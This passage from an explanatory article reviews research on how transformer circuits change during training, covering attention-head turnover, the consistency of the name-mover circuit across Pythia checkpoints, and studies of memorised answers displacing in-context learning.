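At step 200,000, the last checkpoint before the final model, the set of answer-specific heads had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set (1 would mean identical sets). But training ended at step 651,581, so more than two-thirds of it took place between the two. The classification also exaggerates turnover, because a head that starts to help with other facts of the same kind is no longer counted as answer-specific, even if it still helps with the original fact.

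Hakimi and colleagues found that heads were added and reused for new roles, but they didn't ablate the heads, so the study doesn't show that the model stopped depending on any of them. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, seemed more stable, but the researchers note that treating a whole layer as one component can hide changes among its neurons.

Even when attention heads exchange roles, the algorithm can stay the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined up to 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to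 the output.

In Pythia-160M, one attention head became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. On another task, the head that had done most to identify the next item in a sequence lost that ability late in training, just as a different head gained it. For the first task, the researchers also measured how much each step of the algorithm depended on the expected type of head, regardless of which heads filled that role. This dependence was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, and it stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

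Here, new heads replaced the old ones but carried out the same algorithm, so turnover like that in OLMo-7B needn't mean that the computation has changed. However, Tigges and colleagues derived the algorithm from the end of training and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, so they could have missed an additional early method, particularly where the expected heads explained only about half of the effect. They also warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, may behave differently.

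### When stored knowledge displaces learning from context

Some small transformers do change algorithms during training. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the input without changing the weights. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes how a model that can also solve the task by storing the answers in its weights often uses the context first, then gradually switches to the stored answers. The paper's own small model, which sorted points into five classes, slowly lost its ability to use the context.

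*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the internal workings of a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third of the same type as one of them, and the model had to give the third character's label. Each of the 12,800 character types kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or recall it from training.

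The researchers swapped the two labels in the context to see which method the network used. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could both use labels from the context and recall memorized ones. By the end, it gave the memorized label, but only when that label appeared somewhere in the context. Otherwise, its accuracy was barely above chance, so the final method relied on both memory and context.

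Both methods used almost the same heads in the second layer, which find the right label and copy it to the output. The heads in the first layer at first attached information about each character to the label after it, but later attended to the label itself. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging weights between checkpoints of the same run. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, taken after the early circuit had formed, hardly changed their behaviour. When they froze the first layer, the network kept the method it was using at that point.

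The later method replaced the earlier one by reusing its parts. The two methods also helped each other. When the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only the context was useful, a new network struggled to learn, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up using stored labels.

Singh and colleagues capture the competition with a simplified loss:

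$$L=(L_{\text{context}}+\mu)\,L_{\text{stored}}+\alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The vectors a and d represent the parts that only one of the methods uses, and the last term penalizes keeping both. If μ is positive, only the stored method can bring the loss to zero, so it eventually replaces the context method even if it develops more slowly. If μ is zero, whichever method develops faster can remain permanently. The researchers therefore tried making the context method as accurate as the stored one. When they put an exact copy of the final character in the context, instead of another example of its type, in-context learning persisted.

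In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain when such a change happens. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The network can predict the next state by counting the transitions in the sequence so far, which works for any chain, or by identifying which of the K training chains produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities.

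Counting uses an induction head: the first layer links each state to the one before it, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed. For recall, the first layer still links neighbouring states, but the second averages over the whole sequence:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

λ turns each neighbouring pair of states into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, φ, identifies the chain. The last feed-forward layer computes a function ψ that combines φ with the current state to predict the next one. Replacing φ with the average from another chain's sequence made the network predict according to that chain.

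With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them before an induction head could form. Between about 94 and 7,000, the induction head formed and recall later replaced it. Recall needs fewer observations to predict well, so it reaches a lower training loss. Above about 7,000, the network appears unable to store the chains and should keep counting indefinitely. This upper limit is extrapolated from how long counting lasted, which grew roughly as (7,000 − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains, so counting should last about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000.

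The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it about tenfold.

Gibson and colleagues also found replacement with partial reuse, but here the network kept the first layer's function and changed the second's, the reverse of the character task. In both tasks, unlike in grokking, the later method is less general than the one it replaces. The dependence on K resembles the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues, since in both cases a general solution lasts only if the training data are varied enough to disfavour memorisation. But recall displaces counting because it predicts the training sequences better, not because it needs smaller weights.
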